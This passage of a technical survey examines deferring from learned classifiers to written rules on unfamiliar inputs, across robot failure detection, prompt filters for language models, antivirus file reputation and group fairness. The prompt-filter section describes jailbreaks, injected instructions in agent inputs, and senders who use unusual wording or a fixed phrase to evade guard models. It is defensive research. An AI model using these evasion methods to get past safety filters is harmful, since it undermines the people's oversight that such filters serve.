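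| Similarity to past images | 75.5 (100, 49) | 49.5 (12, 13) | 47.4 (50, 55) | 48.9 (18, 20) |
| SAFE-MLP | 53.5 (36, 29) | 48.9 (0, 2) | 50.0 (31, 31) | 52.4 (7, 2) |
| SAFE-LSTM | 53.8 (24, 16) | 48.9 (7, 9) | 53.1 (16, 10) | 51.5 (16, 13) |
| I-FailSense | 54.5 (76, 67) | 50.0 (100, 100) | 50.2 (11, 11) | 49.0 (15, 17) |
| Jev without rules | 51.5 (3, 0) | 50.5 (8, 7) | 50.0 (0, 0) | 50.4 (1, 0) |
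| ViFailback-8B | 79.5 (79, 20) | 64.1 (62, 33) | 59.4 (27, 9) | 51.0 (13, 11) |
| OLED | 83.0 (76, 10) | 71.0 (75, 33) | 69.7 (70, 31) | 54.1 (68, 60) |

On the three real datasets, RND did no better than chance. In simulation, it caught every failure, but only because it flagged almost every run. The tasks were all new, so a high score was often a correct sign of novelty, but it did not indicate which runs would fail. The ViFailBack column is weaker evidence than the others because that test had only 15 successful runs and used a modified RND that was also trained on failures.

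The two *SAFE* detectors, which were trained on failures, did little better than RND here. This is consistent with the policy's internal features mattering a great deal, since the detectors no longer had access to them, but the tasks and robots had also changed.

OLED's advantage came partly from describing what counts as a problem, so a new object or background alone need not trigger an alarm. Without the rules and the tracking of events over time, Jev caught almost nothing. But OLED also struggled on the Franka robot, where it flagged 60% of successful runs. Replacing Jev with the general model GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy on ViFailBack from 71.0% to 75.6%, but increased the time for a typical query from a third of a second to 9 seconds.

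### An alarm without a fallback

These robot studies tested when to defer, but none tested what should happen after the alarm or had a rule-based controller take over. In *SAFE*, an alarm means the robot abandons the task or a person takes over. Römer and colleagues mention that FIPER could be used to call for human help or trigger a safe fallback, but they built neither, and Sun and colleagues leave recovery to future work. OLED's written rules judge the robot's behaviour but do not control it.

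Other research addresses how a robot should respond to an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) assumes that the robot already has an alarm and plans a safe response, such as keeping away from a burning roof. *PROOF* (2026) combines an alarm and a response in a walking robot, which switches to walking without vision when the estimate from its depth camera becomes too uncertain. But the robot learned this fallback in training too, so it is not a set of written rules.

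The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. In 1,000 runs, of which 800 would succeed, FIPER at its average rates would catch 184 of the 200 failures and interrupt 280 of the successes. If every alarm stops the robot, those 280 tasks remain unfinished until someone restarts them. The false alarms would do much less harm if a simple controller could finish most of those tasks.

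## Prompt filters for language models

A prompt filter for a language model always has a fallback, because it can block a prompt or let it through. Many of these filters are learned classifiers, and some senders deliberately look for wording the training data did not cover, so deferral seems an obvious idea. However, a limited search found no published test of a prompt filter that switches to written rules when a visit count is low or an RND score is high. The design below is therefore inferred from the driving, streaming and robot systems, and the evidence about prompts comes from filters that resemble parts of that design.

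### From prompt to decision

The filter needs an archive of prompts that people have labelled "allow" or "block". For each new prompt, it would do the following:

1. Pass the prompt through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Count the labelled prompts whose lists lie within a fixed distance of the new one. RND or the elliptical bonus could replace this count.
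3. If the count reaches the threshold, return the classifier's decision.
4. If it does not, apply the written rules, and if no rule matches, apply the default.

As in the message filter, the counts come only from labelled examples and stay frozen between updates.

This design assumes that the classifier is more reliable where the archive holds many similar prompts, but that assumption fails if harmful and harmless inputs lie close together. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) studied this problem in filters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other programs. A command that sends usage statistics to a company's server looks almost the same as one that sends stolen data to an attacker. For such threats, Yang tried reusing the verdict on the most similar past action, which was right only about 58% of the time. Limiting this method to the closest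 matches did not make it reliable. A trained classifier may do better than a copied verdict, but a high count of similar prompts is weak evidence that it is right about such a command.

Sometimes the text of an instruction does not show whether it is authorised. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) built 123 pairs of cases in which an agent was about to take the same action on the same instruction. The instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted source that the agent had read in the other. An embedding of the instruction alone would be identical in both cases, and so would its count. A language model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

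Ray also proved that no rule or wrapper can beat the best trade-off between misses and false blocks possible with the information it has. A familiarity check can still improve a filter, because real classifiers fall short of that trade-off, probably by more on unfamiliar prompts. But if the wording doesn't reveal whether a request is authorised, the filter needs more information, such as where the text came from.

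### Blocking or allowing by default

Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar prompts arrive, of which 900 are harmless and 100 harmful. The classifier does poorly on them, missing half of the harmful ones and blocking 5% of the harmless ones. One possible fallback is a blocklist that allows everything else. Another is a list of approved requests, such as questions about delivery times, that blocks everything else. The results might be:

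| Who decides the 1,000 prompts | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 50 | 45 |
| Rules that allow by default | 80 | 9 |
| Rules that block by default | 5 | 630 |

Compared with the classifier, rules that allow by default block 36 fewer harmless prompts but let through 30 more harmful ones. This is an improvement only if blocking a harmless prompt is nearly as bad as letting a harmful one through. Rules that block by default stop 45 more harmful prompts than the classifier but also block 585 more harmless ones, or 13 for each additional harmful prompt stopped. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, they would block 143 more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one stopped.

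Real rule systems can differ widely in how many attacks they miss and how many safe instructions they stop. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested filters for simulated household robots that take instructions in everyday language. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, and altered the dangerous ones with five methods meant to get past the robot's safeguards. AgentSpec, which matches the robot's actions against fixed rules, stopped only 3% of the safe instructions but missed 80% of the attacks. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to generate safety conditions and checks each action against them, missed only 7% of the attacks but stopped 91% of the safe instructions. With RoboSafe, the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% with no filter. RoboSafe's checks also took about 23 seconds per task,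 while AgentSpec's took almost no time.

Both systems checked every instruction, whereas a fallback would handle only the unfamiliar ones. If a filter deferred on 5% of harmless instructions and the fallback blocked 91% of those, the fallback would block about 4.6% of all harmless instructions. Deferral can make a very strict fallback tolerable for most users, although people with unusual requests would still find the service almost unusable.

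### Perplexity filters

The first novelty checks for prompts date from 2023. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, describes two checks that blocked any prompt whose perplexity exceeded a threshold. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

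Perplexity filters worked against automated attacks that added unreadable strings to a request. Suppose an 80-token request has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 69, so a filter with a threshold of 50 would catch it. But if the attacker adds the same gibberish to a 400-token request that also has a perplexity of 20, the total rises only to about 27, and the filter would miss it. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, perplexity filters only work against attacks with unreadable text. Other attacks use readable prose or hide the harmful request inside a harmless-looking one.

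Ordinary users could also trigger such a filter by pasting in an error log or a list of part numbers, whose tokens are hard to predict. If the average probability per token were 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100, well above the threshold. According to the survey, evaluations of jailbreak filters often overlooked how many harmless prompts they blocked, so a filter's good detection rate from this period is little guide to how often it would block ordinary users.

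Perplexity also measures how familiar a prompt is to the language model, when what matters is how familiar it is to the classifier. It depends on the language model's training text, which may have included millions of error logs or none, and not on the filter's labelled archive. A well-written request for a new kind of fraud would have low perplexity even if the archive held nothing like it, so the classifier would decide it instead of deferring to the simple rules.

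### Filters trained only on safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the proposed design, because it measures how far a prompt lies from a chosen archive. Its filter, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. T3 uses three embedding models. For each, it calculates four numbers that describe the prompt's position among the safe examples, such as whether the prompt is as close to one of them as that example's own nearest neighbours are. A density model or a one-class support vector machine, like the one in the streaming experiment, then turns the twelve numbers into a novelty score. Some of these numbers depend on the other prompts under test, so the same prompt can score differently when tested with different prompts.

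T3 is equivalent to an extreme form of deferral in which the classifier allows every familiar prompt and the fallback blocks every unfamiliar one. Its errors therefore give some idea of what blocking by default would cost. The table shows the share of safe prompts that each filter blocked when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. PolyGuard is a guard model and Perspective API is a commercial toxicity detector:

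| Source of harmful text | T3, density model | T3, support vector machine | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 3% | 2% | 53% | 52% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 21% | 17% | 54% | 14% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 16% | 17% | 67% | 96% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67% | 59% | 65% | 95% |
| XSTest (requests that test over-blocking) | 81% | 88% | 87% | 74% |

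T3 did extremely well on OffensEval, but this result probably overstates how well it detects harm. The safe prompts came from the same collections of instructions as its training data, while the harmful texts were tweets, so a detector could score well by telling tweets from instructions without recognising harm. When the harmful texts were also requests, T3 usually blocked more than 40% of the safe prompts, except on AdvBench.

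The tests in other languages have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, trained only on English text, performed consistently on harmful prompts in more than 14 languages. But they compared those prompts with safe prompts from their own collection. A filter that blocked every non-English prompt would also have done well, so the result doesn't show that T3 would allow a harmless question in Japanese.

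OR-Bench tests whether filters block harmless prompts that sound sensitive. T3 blocked 22% to 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, while the best guard model on that test, a version of Llama Guard, blocked 15%.

T3 did much better on an attack that disguises harmful requests as students' questions, catching 95% of the attacks while blocking only 4.4% of safe prompts. So harmful prompts can be unfamiliar even when they are written to look ordinary. But T3 was no better than chance on a dataset whose "safe" examples contained profanity and often differed from the harmful ones by only a few words. The other filters that Ganguly and colleagues tried also failed on this dataset. The researchers suggest combining T3 with a reasoning model for borderline cases, which would be much closer to deferral, but they did not test this.

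### Learned filters and rules on new attacks

Some filters already pass difficult prompts from one system to another, but usually based on the current system's confidence. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter, GuardChain, in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* It has three stages: written patterns, a low-compute classifier based on word and character frequencies, and a larger neural network. A prompt moves to the next stage only if the current one cannot classify it confidently.

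Majhi and colleagues trained the classifiers on four collections of attacks and tested them on five others. The smaller classifier confidently labelled 72% of the new attacks harmless, so they never reached the larger network. Words missing from the training data had almost no effect on its decision. A familiarity check based on the same word features could also miss these attacks, because a prompt made entirely of new words would have features close to zero, which the elliptical bonus treats as familiar.

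Sending 20% of the new prompts to the larger network raised GuardChain's F1 score from 0.435 to 0.573. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked prompts that are attacks, and its maximum is 1. However, 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored about 0.985. The larger network caught attacks the classifier had missed, but this test can't show how many harmless users a more sensitive trigger would affect.

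GuardChain also shows a problem with using rules as the fallback. The attacks that fooled its classifier had already passed the written patterns, so checking them against the same patterns again would only apply the default. A fallback for unfamiliar prompts needs either rules the filter has not already applied or a different default.

Rules can also lose accuracy faster than learned systems when the inputs change. Yang's rule system was 95.4% accurate on 630 agent actions similar to those its rules were designed for. On a separate collection, mostly of actions whose danger depends on intent, it was 48.1% accurate, while four language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which raised the system's accuracy to 56%. The new rules caught more threats with a fixed signature, such as a known dangerous command, but did not improve accuracy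 in three categories where intent matters. For actions like these, deferring from a language model to the rules would cause far more errors than it corrected.

Learned filters also perform poorly on some kinds of input. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, on two sets of inputs. In a hand-made set of agent actions, it missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and included injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as an email. The model missed 46% of these and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' own instructions. There were only 35 injected instructions, so the 46% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

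Ray attributes the difference to Llama Guard's training on categories of harmful content, which only partly match the rules an agent should follow. An instruction to transfer money contains no hate or violence, whoever wrote it. A familiarity check might not flag it either, because requests to transfer money are common. In this case, retraining the filter on unauthorised instructions and including each instruction's source in its input would probably help more than deferring to simple rules.

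Some small classifiers generalise well. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its classifier achieves results at or near the best available on prompts from outside its training domain, across three datasets. With such a classifier, deferring to a blocklist could easily make the filter worse.

### Senders who choose the fallback

In driving or streaming, unfamiliar inputs usually arise by chance, but the sender of a prompt can produce them deliberately by choosing unusual wording. If the classifier defers to simple rules on unusual wording, the sender can choose which of the two makes the decision.

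Suppose the classifier misses 15% of a certain kind of harmful request and the rules miss 80%. A sender who can make such a request unfamiliar without triggering a rule gets past the filter at least 80% of the time. The filter could perform very well on ordinary traffic, with only 1% of prompts going to the rules, and still be open to this attack. Keeping the threshold secret gives limited protection, because a sender can try several versions and see which ones get through. Blocking unfamiliar prompts by default removes the incentive to make requests unfamiliar, but it also blocks many harmless prompts.

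One reply is to require both systems to approve an unfamiliar prompt, so that unusual wording no longer lets a harmful prompt bypass the classifier, which is the stronger system. Ray gives limits for the errors of such combinations. With the blocklist from the earlier example, the classifier misses 50% of harmful prompts and the rules miss 80%. Together they miss between 30% and 50%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. They block between 5% and 6% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the classifier alone. The combined filter is never less safe than the classifier, but it may be hardly any safer, because a harmful prompt that the classifier confidently approves still gets through if no rule matches it.

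Replacing the rules with a stronger model addresses those confident mistakes but costs more to run. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a network of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion, and uses the larger one when the smaller one is not confident enough. When it sent 43% of prompts to the larger model, its F1 score was 77.4 out of 100. Sending 62% required 44% more calls to the larger model and raised the score by 3.7 points, to 81.1. If unfamiliar prompts triggered these calls, a sender could also run up the operator's costs by submitting many of them.

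Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained filters on the same data with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning, which makes a filter slower, did not improve accuracy. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit, so reasoning might still help with unfamiliar prompts.

Stronger judges can also be manipulated. Ray added one fixed 16-token phrase to the judges' input without changing the underlying request. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 language models, including one with 70 billion parameters, and did not detectably rise for the other three. An operator would have to test a fallback model against such changes before relying on it.

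Another option is to examine the answer instead of the prompt. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the filter Jev estimates the probability that each prompt is harmful. It allows prompts below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.9 or above. For anything in between, the language model writes an answer, and Jev checks it before release. A familiarity check could send unfamiliar prompts through the same process. An oddly worded but harmless question would then usually get an answer, though the second check would add delay and computation. For an agent, the check has to come before each action, because a payment or a deleted file may be impossible to undo.

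Strict checks on an agent's actions can keep it from completing tasks. When Ray simulated 949 runs of an agent, a strict filter reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls to other programs, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In one group of tasks where no attack had ever succeeded, the filter blocked 85% of the calls, and completion fell from 26% to 16%. Blocking an action can also lead the agent to try something else. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs with and without the filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it.

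An operator can also ask the sender for clarification or refer the prompt to a human reviewer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists both among the possible responses to a filter's verdict. Asking for clarification takes little time, but a dishonest sender can give a false explanation. Human review takes much longer and becomes impractical if too many prompts are unfamiliar, but it also supplies the labels needed to update the archive and retrain the classifier.

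## Rare but harmless inputs: little-seen software and under-represented groups

For more than fifteen years, antivirus companies have judged programs partly by their prevalence, the number of computers or users that have them. Antivirus software is the closest widely used example of software that acts on a visit count, so its record shows what can happen to rare but harmless inputs. Unlike the count in the message filter, prevalence doesn't measure how many labelled examples a classifier has trained on.

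### File reputation

Malware authors often make a slightly different copy of a program for each victim, which defeats lists of known malicious files. *Reputation-based Security* (Ramzan, Seshadri and Nachenberg) describes Symantec's response. From September 2009, its consumer software gave every downloaded program a reputation score based partly on the file's prevalence, age, source and digital signature. A signature identifies the publisher and shows whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed. The median malicious file had fewer than 50 users among Symantec's customers, while the median harmless file had hundreds or thousands.

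The software allowed files with a good reputation, blocked those with a bad one and left the user to decide about the rest. Companies could also set explicit count rules. Ramzan and colleagues suggest that a large bank might require at least 1,000 users and an age of a month, and a small business only 100 users. These were the results for downloads that Symantec's other scanners had already let through:

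| | Allowed | User warned | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless downloads | 97.83% | 1.02% | 1.15% |
| Malicious downloads | 22.14% | 6.22% | 71.65% |

Microsoft's SmartScreen works in a similar way, but Smart App Control, a stricter feature of Windows 11, is closer to the deferral rule. A cloud service predicts whether a program is safe. Microsoft says that when the service can't make a prediction, Smart App Control falls back on a simple rule and runs the program only if it has a signature from a recognised authority. Users can't make an exception for a single program, according to Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions*.

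Microsoft also offers organisations a rule that blocks any program unless it is found on at least 1,000 machines, has reached a minimum age or is on a trusted list (*Attack surface reduction rules deployment overview*). Official guides differ on how to use it. DISA, the US military's IT agency, requires audit mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but lets it run (*Microsoft Defender AV must audit executable files from running*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's blueprint sets the rule to block. Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Intune for Windows 11 v4.0.0 L1* accepts either setting but warns that organisations may find blocking "too strict".

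### What a small developer has to do

SmartScreen tracks the reputation of each file and of each publisher's signing certificate. It identifies a file by its hash, a value that changes if any part of the file does, so an unsigned program has no reputation after each update. Microsoft therefore advises developers to sign every release with the same identity, and sells a signing service for about $10 a month.

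Signing a program doesn't remove the warning at first. Microsoft gives no exact threshold but says a new program can need several weeks and hundreds of clean installs before the warning stops. Developers can't request a manual review for home users' computers, but they can avoid the warnings by publishing through the Microsoft Store. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a blog post by a member of Microsoft's Defender team, tells developers who have signed their files to "just wait". It also says that software used only inside one company may never become common enough to earn a reputation.

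*How can a small software publisher build SmartScreen reputation?* (it audiotranskription, 2026) reports that a German company's installers triggered SmartScreen warnings for more than four months after it renewed its certificate, even though the old certificate had a full reputation and virus scanners found nothing wrong with the files. This is one company's complaint, but it fits Microsoft's account of how reputation grows with downloads.

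Trying to fix the problem can make it worse. In an account published by BCS, the British computing society, a developer describes experiments that Microsoft's system treated as attempts to evade malware detection. The system then flagged even versions of the software that many people had already used.

Larger companies' software can be flagged too. Veritas' *Symantec Endpoint Protection displays the WS.Reputation.1 warning during patch install* explains that a signed, safe patch triggered an alert because very few people had it. Broadcom's *Endpoint Protection detects known good applications as WS.Reputation.1* says that this alert means the file is not yet trusted, not that it is a threat. Endpoint Protection may still quarantine or delete the file, depending on the customer's settings.

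### Files that exist on one machine

In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017) studied files found on exactly one machine, the extreme case of rarity. Norton users who had agreed to share their data provided 12 months of records, covering billions of program files on 100 million computers. About 94% of the files were on a single machine. The figure for 2015 as a whole was 89%, because some files that start on one computer later appear on others.

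There were 80 harmless files of this kind for every malicious one, so a rule that blocked them all would be wrong 98.8% of the time.

The largest source of harmless files, most of which were not obscure products, was Microsoft's .NET system. It compiles programs on the user's computer to suit the hardware, so it usually produces a unique file. Other programs put a serial number inside their files, and interrupted downloads leave fragments that match no other file. Each of these files gets a new hash, just as a date or an order number makes every message new to a count of exact matches.

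In 2015, 86% of known malware files were on a single machine, slightly below the 89% for all files. Knowing that a file is on only one machine therefore barely helps to tell whether it is malicious. Symantec had found a large difference in prevalence, probably because it analysed queries mostly about files people were downloading, whereas Li and colleagues also counted files that computers had generated automatically.

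Looking at the contents of the files worked much better. Li and colleagues built a system that first sets aside files resembling known harmless types and then runs a classifier on the rest. It caught 92.1% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. For 81,000 files in the same proportions, the results would be:

| Method | Malicious files blocked, out of 1,000 | Harmless files blocked, out of 80,000 | Share of blocks that are wrong |
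|---|---|---|---|
| Block every file | 1,000 | 80,000 | 98.8% |
| Li and colleagues' system | 921 | 1,120 | 55% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, more than half of the files the classifier blocked would be harmless, because harmless files are so much more common than malicious ones. But a simple rule that blocks whatever is rare would block 71 times as many harmless files, and the classifier would miss only 79 malicious ones. For these files, deferring to the rule would be much worse than using the classifier.

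### Errors that an average hides

Symantec's false-alarm rate of 1.15% is an average over downloads, so a mistake about a rarely downloaded program barely affects it. Ramzan and colleagues argue that a mistake about a program with a million users matters 200,000 times as much as one about a program with five, and they designed the scoring to minimise errors per download. That makes sense as a measure of total inconvenience, but for the developer of the program with five users, the mistake may stop every sale.

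Out of 10,000 harmless downloads, Symantec's software would block 115 and warn about 102. If 500 of the 10,000 were of little-used programs and all the blocks and warnings fell on those, the software would interrupt 43% of the downloads of little-used programs, and the overall figures would be the same. Symantec's results don't show how the errors were distributed between little-used and popular programs.

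### When abstaining widens the gap

People, like programs, can be under-represented. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined how a classifier's abstaining on low-confidence inputs affects different groups. They measured accuracy on the inputs the classifier still decided, and their experiments used neither a familiarity score nor a fallback.

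They chose five datasets with a misleading cue, which usually goes with one label but not always. In the X-ray dataset, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients whom nobody has treated yet. Each combination of label and cue formed a group, and the last column shows what happened to the group with the lowest initial accuracy:

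| Dataset | Examples | Task | Misleading cue | Weakest group's accuracy as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Rose and fell |
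| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | How one sentence relates to another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the classifier abstained on half of all inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest. The gap between them therefore grew from 12 points to 20.

Abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups. A classifier that abstains on only a few inputs drops the borderline ones first, and it is right on about half of those. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 inputs right in one group and 70 of 100 in another. If it abstains on 10 borderline inputs in each, each group loses 5 correct decisions and 5 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 94.4% (85 of 90) in the stronger group and 72.2% (65 of 90) in the weaker one, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22. If the weaker group had 20 borderline inputs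 instead of 10, and the classifier abstained on all of them, the gap would shrink slightly.

Jones and colleagues proved a condition for a stricter test. They compared the classifier with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong decisions but draws them from the groups at random. If the classifier is right more than half the time on the weakest group, that group can match the reference at every threshold only if

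b(others) / b(weakest) ≤ e(others) / e(weakest)

where b is the density of borderline inputs within a group and e is its error rate before any abstention. In the example, the error rates are 10% and 30%, so the weaker group would need three times as many borderline inputs as the stronger one. In practice a classifier often makes its mistakes on a weak group with high confidence, so few of them are borderline. The weakest groups in the experiments did substantially worse than the reference.

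If a classifier is right less than half the time on a group, abstaining more often can reduce its accuracy on that group, as it did on CelebA. Jones and colleagues proved this for a family of symmetric confidence distributions that includes the bell curve.

Deferral by familiarity could harm a group more directly, by sending nearly all of its messages to the fallback rules. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages, including 200 harmless ones in Icelandic and 400 examples of a new fraud. The classifier gets 180 of the Icelandic messages and 200 of the frauds right. The filter then starts deferring on both kinds to rules that block by default, which get 60 of the Icelandic messages and 380 of the frauds right. Overall, the filter makes 60 more correct decisions, but its accuracy on Icelandic messages falls from 90% to 30%, a drop that would show up only if accuracy were measured separately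 for each group.

### Dialects, languages and unusual phrasing

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found such differences in a widely used toxicity classifier. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times higher for posts in African-American English than for posts in Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher. Ghimire argues that the more serious harm comes from the threshold platforms apply to these scores. For example, if a harmless post scored 0.3 in Standard American English and a similar one scored 0.54 in African-American English, a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would remove only the second.

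Classifiers can misjudge posts from under-represented groups because the training labels are biased, as well as because such posts are rare. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence of this bias. In widely used datasets, features of African-American English correlated with toxicity labels, and models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A familiarity check can't correct this error. If the archive holds thousands of posts in a dialect with biased labels, the count of similar posts will be high and the classifier will repeat the bias with high confidence.

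Written rules may not help either. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, sorts false alarms by cause, including dialect, profanity with no hateful meaning and neutral mentions of a marginalised group. A blocklist would flag non-hateful profanity every time the word was on the list.

For minority languages, a stronger model may be a better fallback than rules. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialised guard models did worse than general-purpose language models on prompts in African languages, blocking harmless prompts or missing harmful ones. Unusual phrasing in English seems easier to handle. The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb the test at school".

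### Blocked inputs that never get a label

Mistakes about rare inputs tend to last, because blocking an input often prevents anyone from finding out that it was harmless. A program earns a reputation through clean installs, and a warning reduces the number of installs. Suppose a program needs 500 clean installs and one user in five ignores the warning. A program with 10,000 downloads a week gets there in less than two days, but one with 30 takes about 83 weeks, by which time the developer has probably released a new version.

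Some security software can be set to block files because little is known about them. When Symantec's business software finds a file that is too new or too rare, it can ask the user what to do. The software quarantines the file if nobody answers within 180 seconds, according to Broadcom's *After upgrading Endpoint Protection clients to 14.3 RU4+ there is an increase*.

A message filter has the same problem. If it lets a fraud through, the victim may complain, and the complaint becomes a label. If it blocks a harmless message, the recipient never sees it and the sender may assume that nobody replied. The archive therefore collects missed frauds but not wrongly blocked messages, so the filter's measured error rate can be low even while it blocks every message in Icelandic. If the service also saves the filter's own decisions as labels, the next classifier will learn to block Icelandic messages,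 and will do so with confidence once their count passes the threshold.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to count sightings of a feature that stays the same when harmless details change. Signing certificates provide such a feature for software, since all the files from one publisher can share a reputation. On one day, Symantec received 416 million queries about signed files and judged 415 million of them almost certainly harmless. But the shared feature has to be stable. Adobe puts different data into each downloaded copy of its Acrobat installer, in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. On computers with a stricter Windows setting, this made the installer count as unsigned. Because every copy also had its own hash, SmartScreen reported the installer as unknown, even though it is one of the most common programs in the world.

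Attackers can exploit shared features too. Malware that uses a stolen certificate gets the certificate's good reputation, and the publisher's legitimate files may lose theirs once the malware is discovered. When Li and colleagues simulated attackers who imitate harmless files, a classifier that used only file names and locations did much worse, while one that also used the file's structure and the system functions it calls was less affected. For text, *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data designed so that a non-Latin script alone doesn't make a prompt look unsafe. Its designers measure false alarms and missed harm separately for each language, which other filters could easily do too.

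Using a separate threshold for each group also takes little compute, but there is less evidence that it works. Li and colleagues used a looser test for setting files aside as harmless when a computer's other software tended to generate unique files. Their whole system outperformed the same classifier without these preliminary steps, but they didn't test the effect of the separate thresholds alone. Smart App Control goes further and turns itself off for developers and others it would interrupt too often. Such users often run code that is unsigned or not widely used, according to *Smart App Control* (2026). Turning the feature off gives them fewer false alarms but also removes its protection.

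For groups of people, the filter would have to infer each sender's language or dialect, which may be intrusive and is often unreliable. A lower familiarity threshold also sends more of a group's messages to the classifier, which helps only if the classifier handles them better than the rules do. If one group is treated more leniently, fraudsters can also imitate that group.

Human review takes more work but provides the missing labels. A reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen blocked messages a month, at two minutes each, needs about three and a half hours. If 60 turn out to be harmless, then about 60% of the filter's blocks are wrong, give or take 10 percentage points. However, a random sample includes few messages from small groups. If 2% of the blocked messages are in Icelandic, the reviewer will see about two a month and need about two years to reach a threshold of 50 labelled examples.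 Reserving 25 of the 100 places for Icelandic messages would cut this to two months, as long as the filter blocks at least 25 a month.

Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes audit mode as a way to test a rule before turning it on. Audit mode needs fewer staff, but the rule doesn't stop any malware during the test, and someone still has to judge which of the recorded files are harmless.

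Reviewed inputs are most useful if they are added to the training set, because approval of a single item may not last. Broadcom warns that a file it has approved can trigger the alert again after an update. The choice of training examples also matters. Li and colleagues' classifier got worse when they tried to balance the training data by discarding harmless files at random, probably because small groups of similar files almost disappeared. They got better results by thinning out the largest groups and adding three files from every group, however small.

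Jones and colleagues found that they could remove most of the disparity they had observed by training with group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error. With these classifiers, accuracy in the weakest groups rose with more abstention at close to the reference's rate, though small gaps remained on two of the datasets. Of the remedies, this one has the strongest evidence for groups of people, but it requires accurate labels and a record of each training example's group. Reviewers who misread a dialect would add their own mistakes to the archive, so a service should have people who know the dialect check those messages.

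## How the threshold is set and the result tested

A familiarity score needs a threshold before it can be used as a deferral rule, and designers have chosen thresholds in very different ways. Deferral helps only if the fallback makes fewer errors than the learned model on the inputs the fallback receives, and the last column of this table gives the evidence on whether it does.

| System | What it counts or scores | Fallback | Choice of threshold | Evidence that the fallback does better on its inputs |
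|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB (policies learned from a log) | Visits to each state and action | The policy that produced the log | By hand, mostly between 5 and 20 | Tests compared whole policies |
| Zhou and colleagues (left turn) | Training updates in similar states, and the votes of ten networks | Rule-based planner | By hand | One recorded turn, otherwise overall success rates |
| Rotman and colleagues (streaming) | Novelty of download speeds, or disagreement in an ensemble | Buffer-Based | Fixed for the novelty detector; ensembles matched to it on familiar data | Usually better over whole unfamiliar datasets |
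| RuleFuser (driving) | Evidence from a density model | Rule-based planner, mixed in gradually | Best safety score on separate data from the training city | Better over all of Singapore, no better over all of Boston |
| FIPER (robots) | RND error and scatter of plans | None | From successful runs | None |
| T3 (prompts) | Distance from safe prompts | Block | Set to catch 95% of harmful prompts | None, as there was no classifier to compare |
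| Windows prevalence rule | Number of machines with the file | Block | 1,000 machines | For files on one machine, blocking all of them was far worse than using a classifier |

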